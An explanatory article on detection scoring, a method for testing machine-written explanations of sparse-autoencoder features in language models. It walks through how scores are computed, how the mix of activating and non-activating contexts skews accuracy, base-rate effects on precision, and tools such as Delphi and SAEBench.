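# Detection scoring: testing explanations of language-model features by classifying text contexts

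## What is a feature explanation, and why does it need a score?

Detection scoring tests short, machine-written explanations of the units inside a language model. Researchers look for units that become active on particular kinds of text, then ask a language model to describe what each one responds to, such as feminine pronouns or mentions of a certain bridge. They give this explanation to a language model along with new snippets of text, and the model picks out the snippets on which it expects the unit to be active. The explanation's score depends on how accurately the model classifies the snippets. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed the method in a July 2024 blog post. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, describes it in full.

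### Neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, the smallest computing unit in the network. One could try to find out what a model represents by checking which texts give each neuron a high value.

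This works poorly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of text than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This can work because any one piece of text has only a few of these properties, so the combinations seldom interfere with each other. Google DeepMind (2024) thinks a language model can probably detect millions or even billions of properties, though any single activation mixes only a few of them.

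A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first. Its encoder takes the list of activations for a token, written x, and computes a far longer list of values from it, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x from the few values that are not zero:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a fixed direction (a pattern across the original activations), and each f(x) is the amount of that direction in the mixture. Training reduces both the error in the rebuilt list and a penalty on the size of the f values. The penalty drives most of these values to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep a fixed number of the largest values and set the rest to zero instead of using a penalty. Each hidden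 unit of the autoencoder is called a feature, and its f value is the feature's activation on that token. A feature is active on a token when this value is above zero.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. One feature in the largest set responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to discussions of neuroscience. The activations rebuilt from the features accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the originals, so a set of features can leave out much of what the model represents.

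Individual features don't match a single concept perfectly either. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for which "Arabic script" is a good but approximate description. Arabic text made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25 percent where the feature was barely active and 98 percent where it was strongly active. The feature also failed to fire on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different feature fired instead.

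### How a language model writes the explanation

After training, a feature has a number but no name. To name it, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record where the feature is active, and cut out a short window of text, called a context, around each of those places. They then show a set of these contexts to the explainer, a language model asked to describe what they have in common.

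Paulo and colleagues recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text and gave the explainer, Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 contexts of 32 tokens each for every feature. They marked the active tokens in each context, listed the activation strengths after it, and prompted the explainer to describe the pattern concisely. The prompt also included a worked example whose contexts contain the marked phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", with the explanation "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

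Paulo and colleagues expect their set-up to miss features that depend on more text than fits in the explainer's 32-token window, and they left those features for later work.

Explanations vary a good deal in how specific they are. Paulo and colleagues picked a sentence at random and listed the explanations of several features active on it. One reads "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", which a reader could easily apply to a new text. Another covers various nouns for sports, social groups and objects, often related to identity, community or competition, and it is hard to say what that would exclude. The explainer may have missed a pattern, or the feature may have no simple pattern. Even the more specific explanation could be wrong, and a reader couldn't tell from its wording alone.

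### Why people cannot check them all

A person can check an explanation by reading the texts on which the feature is active. When Bricken and colleagues did this, one author rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, and looked at weak activations as well as strong ones. They describe the work as "labor intensive", and it covered 412 ranges of activation across 162 features and neurons.

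OpenAI had met the same difficulty with neurons. Its May 2023 announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, notes that inspection by hand does not scale to large models, and describes using GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's scale, where 1 is the best. Neurons are harder to explain than features, so this proportion does not apply to features, but the result is a good reason to test machine-written explanations before trusting them.

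Sparse autoencoders then gave researchers far more to explain. In the largest one Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65 percent of the features were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, but some 12 million remained. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about a century to spend one minute on each, and this is one autoencoder on one layer of one model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, from December 2025, presents autoencoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model up to 27 billion parameters.

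Writing explanations has become cheap. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that its pipeline could process 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 in Llama 3.1 fees, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods. Checking explanations produced at that price requires a method that is about as cheap.

### The explanation as a classifier

An explanation of a feature is a claim about which texts activate it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, calls a feature description "a hypothesis about its behavior". Such a hypothesis can be wrong about a particular text. For example, the explanation "feminine pronouns" is wrong about a passage on tax law that activates the feature but contains no pronouns.

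EleutherAI's proposal builds on this by treating the explanation as a classifier that sorts contexts into those that activate the feature and those that do not. Because the explanation is written in English, a language model, called the scorer, reads and applies it. The scorer may be the same model as the explainer. It receives the explanation and a few contexts that the explainer did not receive, but not the activations. It predicts, yes or no, whether each context activates the feature, and the researchers compare its answers with the recorded activations. Nobody has to judge whether the explanation sounds plausible, and the correct answers are easy to obtain because the autoencoder computes them for any text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had already tested explanations as claims that a neuron activates on all and only the strings that fit them.

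Reducing activation to yes or no discards information about its strength. Paulo and colleagues accept this loss because features are sparse. They argue that when a feature is zero almost everywhere, most of the variation in its activation lies in whether it is active at all. A predictor that output only zero or the feature's average active value could therefore capture most of the variation. The argument is reasonable, but it suits some features better than others. Weak activations of the Arabic-script feature usually occur on text that isn't Arabic, yet a yes-or-no test counts them the same as strong ones.

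A classifier can accept too much or too little, and the standard measures of these two errors are precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted contexts that activate the feature. Recall is the share of activating contexts that the scorer accepts. Neither is very useful alone, because the explanation "any text at all" has perfect recall, and an explanation that fits only a single activating sentence has perfect precision.

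EleutherAI illustrates the two failures with a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". If the explainer writes "the word stop", the scorer will accept every context in which the feature is active, so recall is high. But it will also accept bus stops and stop signs, so precision is low. If the explainer writes "stop after don't", precision is high because everything the scorer accepts is correct, but recall is low because it misses every "won't stop".

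In a hypothetical test, 40 contexts contain the word "stop": 10 with "don't stop", 10 with "won't stop", and 20 with neither phrase. The scorer is assumed to apply each explanation without error.

| Explanation | Contexts accepted | Correct among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word stop" | 40 | 20 | 50% | 100% |
| "Stop after don't" | 10 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| "Stop after don't or won't" | 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

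The broad explanation does badly in this test only because all 20 non-activating contexts contain the word "stop", which appears in few passages of ordinary text.

The example comes from a real "don't stop" neuron. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in the full paper behind OpenAI's announcement, credit Leo Gao with finding it and with being the first to notice that the explanations were too broad. At that time, researchers scored an explanation by asking a model to predict every token's activation from it, then correlating the predictions with the real values. Gao and colleagues later pointed out that an explanation covering all instances of "stop" scored high on this test, because the score depended far more on recall than on precision. They expected the problem to get worse as autoencoders grow, since features then become rarer and more specific, and a loose explanation covers more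 text that doesn't activate the feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) identifies OpenAI's token-by-token scoring and EleutherAI's system, which is built around detection, as the two dominant approaches in current practice.

### What researchers do with the score

Paulo and colleagues give three uses for a score, the first of which is to filter out bad explanations. Some features may have no simple description, but the explainer will still write an explanation for them. A low score lets a researcher set that explanation aside before anyone relies on it.

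Researchers also use scores to tune the pipeline that produces the explanations. Paulo and colleagues used a test set of more than 500 features to try out design choices, including whether the explainer should reason step by step before it answers. Step-by-step reasoning slowed the process considerably without significantly improving the scores, so they left it out of their main experiments. They also suggest that scores could be used as a feedback signal to train better explainers.

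The third use is to compare autoencoders. A researcher averages the scores of many features from each autoencoder to see whether one autoencoder's features are easier to explain than another's. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, autoencoders with more features scored higher, and their features scored well above neurons, even when the researchers made the neurons sparse by counting only the most active ones on each token.

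Someone filtering explanations treats a low score as evidence against the explanation, while someone comparing autoencoders treats it as evidence against the features. To tell which is responsible, a researcher has to hold one side fixed, for instance by using the same explainer, prompt and scorer for both autoencoders.

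## How is a detection score computed, step by step?

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a real feature that is active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer described it as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that these words often indicate a return or a reversal. Computing a detection score for this explanation requires a record of where the feature is active, a set of test contexts taken from that record, and the scorer's answer for each context.

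### Recording activations and choosing contexts

Paulo and colleagues take their 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text. They feed these to the model in sequences of 256 tokens and save the activations of every feature. The later steps use these saved activations, so a researcher can try a new explainer or prompt without rerunning the original model.

Most features are active on less than 0.1 percent of the sample. This leaves plenty of contexts where a given feature is inactive, but sometimes too few where it is active. One of the autoencoders in the study was trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B and has about 131,000 features per layer. On average, 30 percent of its features were active at most 200 times in the whole sample, and 15 percent were never active.

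Some of these features only look dead because of how the researchers collected the record. Only 5 percent of the features never fired on sequences of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder, and 1 percent never fired on 256-token sequences from the Pile, a collection closer to the autoencoder's training text. A feature that does fire can still be too rare to test in full, because the procedure requires 140 different contexts in which it is active.

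Forty of those contexts go to the explainer, and the other 100 go into the test. The two groups have to be separate. Otherwise the explainer could write "the phrases 'forced to retreat' and 'circle back'" and score well on the contexts it copied them from, even though that explanation would miss most other mentions of going back.

The test set contains 100 contexts on which the feature is active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it is not active.

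### What the scorer reads

In most of their experiments, Paulo and colleagues use the same Llama model as explainer and scorer. They shuffle the test contexts and show them to the scorer five at a time with the explanation, so a full test of 200 contexts takes 40 calls. The scorer sees plain text, without the marks on active tokens that the explainer sees, because those marks would reveal the answer.

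The prompt instructs the model to act as a meticulous linguistics researcher. The model receives a feature of text, such as male pronouns, followed by several examples, and must determine which examples have the feature. It must answer only with a Python list containing, in order, a 1 for each example that has the feature and a 0 for each that doesn't. For the feature about returning and retreating, a good scorer would write 1 for "were forced to retreat" and 0 for a context about frozen pizzas.

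The prompt also includes several solved examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. The explanation in one of them is about positions in American football, specifically the tight end, a player who both blocks and catches passes. Five contexts follow it:

| Context | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|
| A photo caption about a tight end for the Patriots | 1 |
| The names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* | 0 |
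| A college defensive end speaking at a media day | 0 |
| A note about videos that are not eligible for advertising | 0 |
| A team's line, with its tackles and guards named | 1 |

The solved example accepts one of the contexts about the defensive end and the line but rejects the other, and these answers are hard to reconcile. Defensive end, tackle and guard are all football positions other than tight end, so a scorer should accept both contexts if it accepts any football position and reject both if it accepts only tight ends.

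This is probably because Paulo and colleagues adapted the example from their prompt for fuzzing, a related test in which the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a context fit the explanation. The fuzzing prompt contains the same three football contexts and answers. In that prompt, 0 is correct for the context about the defensive end because the marked words, "to the", have nothing to do with football. That reason doesn't apply in the detection prompt, which has no marks.

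The detection prompt has another leftover from the fuzzing prompt, an instruction to return 1 if the sentence is "correctly labeled" and 0 if the tokens are "mislabeled". The tokens in a detection test have no labels, so the instruction makes no sense if taken literally.

The football example could lead a scorer to reject contexts that fit an explanation only loosely, and so accept fewer positives, though a capable model can probably work out the task from the rest of the prompt. This matters more to someone who reads a single score as a measure of how good an explanation is than to someone comparing two autoencoders with the same prompt, since both sets of scores then have the same flaw.

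### Turning the answers into a score

The researchers now compare the scorer's list with the saved activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write out the rule formally. For a context c, let z(t) be the feature's activation on the token at position t. The true label of the context is

y(c) = 1 if z(t) > 0 for at least one position t in c, and 0 otherwise.

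A context with y(c) = 1 is a positive, and a context with y(c) = 0 is a negative. If ŷ(c) is the scorer's answer for the same context, then

detection score = (number of test contexts with ŷ(c) = y(c)) / (number of test contexts).

Under this definition, the scorer gets full credit for accepting a positive even if it based that decision on a word other than the active token.

The definition also causes a problem for contexts cut from longer sequences, because the language model may have read up to 256 tokens by the time the feature fired, while the scorer reads only 32. Suppose a feature fires on the names of people described earlier in the text as doctors. If the word "doctor" comes 50 tokens before the name, it falls outside the context. The scorer then can't tell that the person is a doctor and may well answer 0, even though the explanation is right.

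The number of test contexts determines how finely the score can vary. Gerasimov and colleagues used detection scores to study whether features that reappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start are easier to explain than those that don't. They tested each explanation on 14 contexts, so one changed answer moves a score by about 0.07, compared with 0.005 in a test with 200 contexts.

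An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose a test contains 100 positives and 100 negatives, and the scorer accepts 68 of the positives and 8 of the negatives. There are four possible outcomes for a context, and researchers count each of them:

| | Scorer answers 1 | Scorer answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature is active (100 contexts) | 68 true positives | 32 false negatives |
| Feature is not active (100 contexts) | 8 false positives | 92 true negatives |

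A false negative is a context that the scorer rejected although the feature was active on it. A false positive is a context that the scorer accepted although the feature was not active on it. The true positives and true negatives are the correct answers, so the score, which is the scorer's accuracy, is

(68 + 92) / 200 = 0.80.

This is slightly better than the median detection score of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues report for the autoencoder with 131,000 features. The middle half of the scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85.

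A scorer that accepted 92 of the positives and 32 of the negatives would also be right 160 times out of 200, giving the same accuracy of 0.80. Those counts would suggest that the explanation is too broad, whereas the original counts suggest that it is too narrow. Someone trying to improve the explanation needs to know which problem it has, and can't tell from the accuracy alone.

Some researchers calculate the score from the two rows of the table separately. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and their explanations, does this for fuzzing, using 100 contexts of each kind. It averages the share of positives that the scorer accepts and the share of negatives that the scorer rejects. In the example, this gives (0.68 + 0.92) / 2, which is again 0.80. The two methods agree here only because the test has as many positives as negatives.

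### Why the scorer gives short yes-or-no answers

For each call, the scorer returns a list of five ones and zeros. Paulo and colleagues estimate that this takes 12 tokens, or 240 tokens for every 100 contexts. They estimate that the scorer reads about 17,000 tokens for those 100 contexts, of which a provider can store 11,900 and reuse them between calls.

Putting several contexts in one call reduces the amount of text the scorer has to process. Each call includes roughly 600 tokens of reusable text, mostly instructions and solved examples, and only about 250 new tokens. With one context per call instead of five, the scorer would process the reusable text 100 times instead of 20, for a total of about 60,000 tokens. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 contexts each, with five contexts per call, costs $588 using the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Using 200 contexts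 per feature would cost about twice that.

The low cost lets researchers test each explanation on more contexts, including ones where the feature is only weakly active. Asking about whole contexts also lets smaller, faster models do the scoring reliably, according to EleutherAI's 2024 post, because judging whether a passage fits a description is closer to what language models encounter in training than assigning a number to every token.

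A drawback of putting contexts together is that the scorer can compare them. A context about moving a meeting to Thursday might seem to fit the explanation "directional movement or change" when the other four are about food and music, but seem a poor fit beside two contexts about armies in retreat. Shuffling prevents this from consistently favouring one kind of context, but an individual answer can still depend on which other contexts are in the call.

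The scorer might also tend to use both labels, positive and negative, in every call. With 100 positives and 100 negatives in random order, about 6 percent of calls, or two or three out of 40, contain only one kind. A scorer that always gave both labels would make mistakes on those calls even with a perfect explanation.

Yes-or-no answers also don't show the scorer's confidence. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next, so a researcher could look up how likely the scorer was to write 1 instead of 0 for a given context. If the probability of a 1 is 0.51 for one context and 0.99 for another, the scorer will usually write 1 for both, and the result won't include the difference.

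Paulo and colleagues believe that these probabilities could improve detection and fuzzing. A researcher could use them to rank the contexts from most to least likely to activate the feature, then choose how sure the scorer must be before an answer counts as a yes. This might help when a scorer ranks the contexts well but accepts too few of them. But the researcher needs access to the probabilities, whereas any language model that can follow the instructions can write a list of ones and zeros.

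Sometimes a scorer does not follow the instructions for formatting its answer. It might write a sentence instead of a list, or return four digits for five contexts, so that nobody can tell which context it skipped. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for the method's software, includes no rule for malformed answers. For simulation scoring, OpenAI's token-by-token method, EleutherAI used a tool that forces the model to produce valid output, which made the test slower.

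The rule for handling malformed responses can change the score. Suppose that 4 of the 40 calls in the invented example return malformed responses, and that the scorer would otherwise have judged four of the five contexts correctly in each of those four calls. If the researcher drops those calls, 144 of the remaining 180 answers are correct, and the score is still 0.80. If the researcher counts the 20 missing answers as wrong, the score falls to 144 out of 200, or 0.72.

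Malformed answers were probably rare in EleutherAI's tests. When it measured the cost of detection and fuzzing with Llama 3 70B in 2024, the answers for five contexts averaged 11.99 tokens, with a reported variation of 0.13. The lengths would have varied much more if the model had often written sentences instead of lists. A smaller model, or one that follows instructions less reliably, might produce more malformed answers, so it is worth checking how many answers are usable after changing the scorer.

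### The Delphi library

EleutherAI publishes the software as an open-source library called Delphi. Version 0.1.3 works with sparse autoencoders and with transcoders, which are similar networks that predict a layer's output from its input. Users can run the explainer and scorer on their own computers or pay to use models through OpenRouter, an online service that offers models from many companies.

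A single command runs the whole procedure. In EleutherAI's example, the command records activations over 10 million tokens, writes explanations for 100 features in one layer of Pythia-160M, a small model, and scores the explanations by detection. It then reports the four counts, a histogram of the accuracies, and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. Detection appears in the example code as "RecallScorer", although the test includes negatives and so measures more than recall.

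Besides detection, Delphi offers fuzzing and a modified version of OpenAI's simulation scoring. It also offers surprisal scoring and embedding scoring, which do not ask a model for yes-or-no answers. Surprisal scoring measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict the text of a context, and embedding scoring uses a small model to measure how similar the explanation and the context are in meaning.

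The Delphi library has changed since Paulo and colleagues ran their experiments. EleutherAI keeps the paper's code in a separate branch and warns that the current version may work slightly differently. The default source of text is also no longer RedPajama-v2. A new Delphi score is therefore directly comparable with a score in the paper only if the researcher has matched the settings. Published scores are easier to interpret when reported with the library version, the scorer and the source of the contexts.

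One of Delphi's newer options replaces randomly drawn negatives with contexts that resemble the positives in meaning but do not activate the feature. For the feature about returning and retreating, Delphi might find a passage about an army that held its ground, which is much harder to tell apart from a retreat than a passage about frozen pizzas. Turning this option on also switches Delphi to an explainer that receives negatives alongside the positives, so that it is less likely to describe something the two have in common. Because the explanation changes too, a researcher who wants to know the effect of harder negatives alone has to score the same explanation on both random and similar negatives.

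## How many activating and non-activating contexts should the test contain?

A detection test needs both activating and non-activating contexts. With only activating contexts, the explanation "any text at all" would get a perfect score, and with only non-activating contexts, so would an explanation that fits no text. The proportions also matter, because with the same explanation and the same error rates, a scorer can get an accuracy of 0.75 or 0.85 depending on how many contexts of each kind the test contains.

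### Why researchers don't sample ordinary text

Features are too rare for the test to copy the proportions of ordinary text by drawing contexts at random. If a feature is active on one context in a thousand, 200 random contexts contain 0.2 activating ones on average, and about 82 percent of such samples contain none. On those samples, a scorer that rejected every context would be right 200 times out of 200.

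A larger sample would solve the problem, but it would be expensive. A researcher would need about 100,000 random contexts to find 100 positives. At the rate Paulo and colleagues estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring them would cost nearly $6 per feature, compared with about one cent for a test of 200 contexts. Scoring all 131,000 features in their autoencoder would cost roughly $770,000 instead of $1,500.

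How rare a feature is depends on whether one counts tokens or contexts. The average rate per token is the number of features active on a typical token divided by the number of features in the autoencoder. In the autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 features are active at once, so with 131,000 features, the average feature is active on less than 0.05 percent of tokens.

The base rate that matters for detection is the rate per context, which is higher than the rate per token. One active token makes a 32-token context a positive, so the rate per context can be up to 32 times the rate per token. If a feature is active on 1,000 of 10 million tokens, its rate per token is 0.01 percent. Those 10 million tokens make 312,500 contexts. If every activation falls in a different context, 0.32 percent of the contexts are positives. If the activations come in runs of ten tokens,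 each inside a single context, only 0.03 percent are. Longer contexts raise the rate, to 1.3 percent for 128-token contexts with scattered activations. A base rate is therefore hard to interpret without the context length.

Paulo and colleagues write that activating contexts are less than 0.01 percent of the relevant contexts for each feature. This seems too low for 32-token contexts. If the contexts don't overlap, a feature would have at most 31 activating contexts in their whole sample, and their procedure needs 140. The figure is more plausible as a rate per token. Either way, activating contexts are so scarce that researchers collect them separately and then decide how many non-activating ones to add.

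### The test sets in use

In its 2024 post, EleutherAI used 50 activating contexts, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random non-activating contexts. Paulo and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the EleutherAI post, used 100 of each.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use the smallest of these tests in *SAEBench*, a benchmark with eight measures for comparing sparse autoencoders. They describe the test as similar to EleutherAI's detection score. They apply it to 1,000 features from each autoencoder, leaving out dead features, and record activations over 2 million tokens in sequences of 128 tokens. They ignore padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

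A language model writes each feature's explanation after reading sequences in which the active tokens are marked. These are the sequences with the highest activations, plus others chosen by importance-weighted sampling, in which a sequence's chance of selection is proportional to its activation.

The test set for the feature contains 14 sequences:

- 2 with the highest activations
- 2 chosen by importance-weighted sampling
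- 10 chosen at random from the rest of the data

Karvonen and colleagues shuffle the sequences and give them, unmarked, to GPT-4o mini along with the explanation. The model predicts which sequences activate the feature, and the feature's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

The test is so small probably because evaluating each autoencoder was meant to take no more than one or two hours. This measure takes about nine minutes on a single graphics card for an autoencoder with 16,000 features.

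In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) add a third group of contexts to the usual two. They test each explanation on up to 50 positives, up to 50 random negatives, and up to 50 negatives chosen because a similar feature is active on them. A rare feature may have fewer than 50 positives because the test articles contain only about 500,000 tokens. They use detection to check whether features become easier to explain after correcting for a handful of unusually large activation values, which distort several common measures of autoencoder quality.

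| Test | Positives | Negatives | Reported as |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, 2024 post | 50 | 20 random | Balanced accuracy |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 | 100 | Accuracy |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 4 | 10 random | Accuracy |
| Delisle and Tan | Up to 50 | Up to 50 random and up to 50 similar | AUROC, separately for each kind of negative |

### How the mix changes the accuracy

Accuracy is an average over all the contexts in a test, so the more common kind counts for more. If π is the share of positives in the test set, then

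accuracy = π × (share of positives accepted) + (1 − π) × (share of negatives rejected).

If a test contains unequal numbers of activating and non-activating contexts, a scorer can get more than half of them right without reading any. In the SAEBench test, rejecting all 14 sequences gives an accuracy of 10/14, or 0.71, provided that none of the random sequences happens to activate the feature. In EleutherAI's 2024 design, where most contexts are activating, accepting everything gives 50/70, which is also 0.71. With 100 contexts of each kind, either strategy gives 0.50, so the median score of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues report for their large autoencoder is well above what either would achieve on their test. On the SAEBench test, 0.74 would be only slightly better than rejecting everything.

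The mix also affects scorers that do read the text. In the previous section's invented example, the scorer accepted 68 percent of positives and 8 percent of negatives with a narrow explanation, and 92 and 32 percent with a broad one. The table gives the scorer's expected accuracy with each explanation, using the proportions from three of the published tests.

| Positives / negatives | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation | Accept everything | Reject everything |
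|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 / 20 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 4 / 10 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The explanations and the scorer are the same in every row, but the broad explanation is clearly more accurate than the other when most contexts are positive, and less accurate by the same margin when most are negative. A researcher who chose between the two explanations by accuracy would make opposite choices with the two unequal tests. This is a good reason not to compare accuracies from tests with different proportions, and not to tune an explainer's prompt on one mix without checking it on another.

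EleutherAI avoided the problem in 2024 by reporting balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on activating contexts and the accuracy on non-activating contexts. Neuronpedia uses the same measure for fuzzing. With balanced accuracy, both explanations score 0.80 in every row, and both empty strategies score 0.50.

### How many of each kind are enough

Equal weighting doesn't make a small group of contexts more informative. With four positives, the scorer can accept only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of them. If an explanation allows the scorer to recognise 68 percent of a feature's positives in the long run, the scorer has about a one in five chance of recognising all four in the test, and a 38 percent chance of recognising two or fewer. A researcher deciding whether to trust this one explanation learns little from such a result.

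This is less of a drawback for SAEBench, which compares autoencoders. With 1,000 features per autoencoder, the scorer judges 14,000 sequences, and chance errors on individual features mostly cancel out. If every feature had the error rates of the narrow explanation above, the random choice of test sequences would typically shift the autoencoder's average score by only about 0.003. The choice of features adds variation too, but testing more features also reduces that. For a fixed budget, it is usually better to compare autoencoders using many features with a few contexts each, whereas filtering individual explanations requires many contexts per feature.

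A small test makes it hard to tell whether an explanation misses part of what the feature responds to, if activating contexts are scarce, or how much unrelated text it would match, if non-activating ones are. More activating contexts are particularly useful when the feature has several uses. EleutherAI's 20 non-activating contexts are enough to show that an explanation like "any text at all" is too broad, but each one wrongly accepted adds 5 percentage points to the false positive rate.

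### Precision depends on the base rate

A test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating contexts compares the two groups fairly, but it misrepresents how the scorer would perform on ordinary text. With 100 contexts of each kind, the scorer with the narrow explanation accepts 68 activating and 8 non-activating contexts, so its precision is 68/76, or about 0.89.

Now suppose the same scorer reads a million contexts of ordinary text, with one positive in every thousand:

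| | Contexts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Feature is active | 1,000 | 680 |
| Feature is not active | 999,000 | 79,920 |

Only 680 of the 80,600 accepted contexts activate the feature, so precision falls from 89 percent to 0.8 percent. The scorer still accepts 8 percent of the negatives, but the test now has 999 negatives for every positive instead of one.

The explanation still carries some information, since a context that the scorer accepts is about eight times as likely as a random one to activate the feature. But if someone used the explanation to predict where the feature is active in a large collection of text, expecting a precision of 0.89, more than 99 percent of the contexts they picked out would not activate it. The broad explanation has a precision of 0.74 in the balanced test and 0.003 in ordinary text. Accuracy is a poor measure here because rejecting all of the million contexts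 would give an accuracy of 0.999, higher than the 0.92 that the scorer achieves with the narrow explanation.

A researcher can correct for this without running another test. The saved activations show how often the feature is active, so the base rate is available for the cost of counting. If π now stands for the base rate, then

precision = π × (share of positives accepted) / [π × (share of positives accepted) + (1 − π) × (share of negatives accepted)].

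The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the share of negatives the scorer accepts, and for rare features that estimate must be extremely precise. Suppose the scorer rejects all 100 random negatives in a test. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, it could still accept up to 3 percent of negatives in general. If it accepts 68 percent of positives and the base rate is one in a thousand, its precision in ordinary text could be anywhere from 2 percent to 100 percent. If the test had only 20 negatives and the scorer rejected them all, the upper limit on the share it accepts would be 14 percent, and with ten it would be 26 percent.

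To show that at least half of the contexts the scorer accepts in ordinary text would be correct, the researcher would need about 4,400 random negatives, and the scorer would have to reject all of them. A detection test of the usual size is too small for this and can only show that an explanation separates a feature's positives from typical unrelated text.

### What random negatives miss

Even that result is weak evidence about mistakes on text that resembles the positives. For the "don't stop" feature, the overly broad explanation "the word stop" wrongly predicts activation on contexts such as "bus stop", which random negatives seldom include. If one context in 500 contains the word without activating the feature, a sample of 100 random negatives has an 82 percent chance of including no such context. The scorer then accepts all the positives and rejects all the negatives, so the broad explanation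 gets a perfect score, as the correct one would. With only 20 random negatives, the chance of this is 96 percent.

An explanation that is too narrow loses points on the positives. For example, "stop after don't" misses every positive that contains "won't stop". If half the positives are of this kind, the explanation scores 0.75 in a balanced test. A detection test with random negatives therefore penalises narrow explanations much more reliably than broad ones, and tuning an explainer to raise the score may push it towards explanations that are too broad.

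In 2024, EleutherAI called random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision". It also had a language model write ten new texts to fit each explanation, then checked whether they activated the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations, the texts did not. EleutherAI thought the explanations might have left out essential context or the model might have written poor examples, so the result only suggests that some explanations were too broad.

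In *Semantic Regexes*, which tests a structured language for describing features, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) compute detection scores from activating and random examples. They take a similar view of the method, grouping these scores with measures closer to recall than to precision. They write that a slightly broad description can score as well as an ideal one, so they also measure whether text generated from a description activates the feature.

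Detection itself can address this problem by using negatives that resemble the positives, as one of Delphi's options now does. In 2024, EleutherAI proposed finding them through similar features. Features whose decoder directions are close together often respond to related text, so a context that activates one of these neighbours, but not the feature under test, is likely to be a harder case than random text. For example, if the explanation is "the word stop", a neighbour that responds to "bus stop" would supply the negatives needed to test it. The early version did not fully account for features that are active together, and EleutherAI put its results in an appendix.

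Delisle and Tan use the same idea and report scores against both random negatives and harder ones, which are more similar to the positives. They tested 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight models and measured AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote the explanations and Mistral Small judged them, the average across the eight models was 0.79 against random negatives and 0.68 against harder ones. When the two swapped roles, the averages were 0.76 and 0.68. The score was lower against harder negatives in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.04 and 0.16. The harder negatives therefore removed between 30 and 40 percent of the scorer's average advantage over chance.

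Harder negatives can also change the result of a comparison between autoencoders. Delisle and Tan trained some autoencoders after removing the single direction that accounts for most of the variation in a model's activations. They tested the 100 features in each autoencoder whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. For GPT-2, with Mistral writing the explanations, removing the direction raised the score from 0.67 to 0.72 against random negatives, but the score against harder negatives went from 0.63 to 0.62. Qwen2.5-7B also improved only against random negatives, by a larger amount. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote the explanations, both models improved against both kinds of negatives, so the results with harder negatives give reason to doubt only part of the improvement.

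Harder negatives are much more common in the test than in ordinary text, so the precision measured on them isn't the precision a user would see. A score against harder negatives also depends on how similar they are to the activating contexts, which makes it difficult to compare across studies that select negatives differently. Delisle and Tan report this score separately from the score on random negatives, which keeps both usable.

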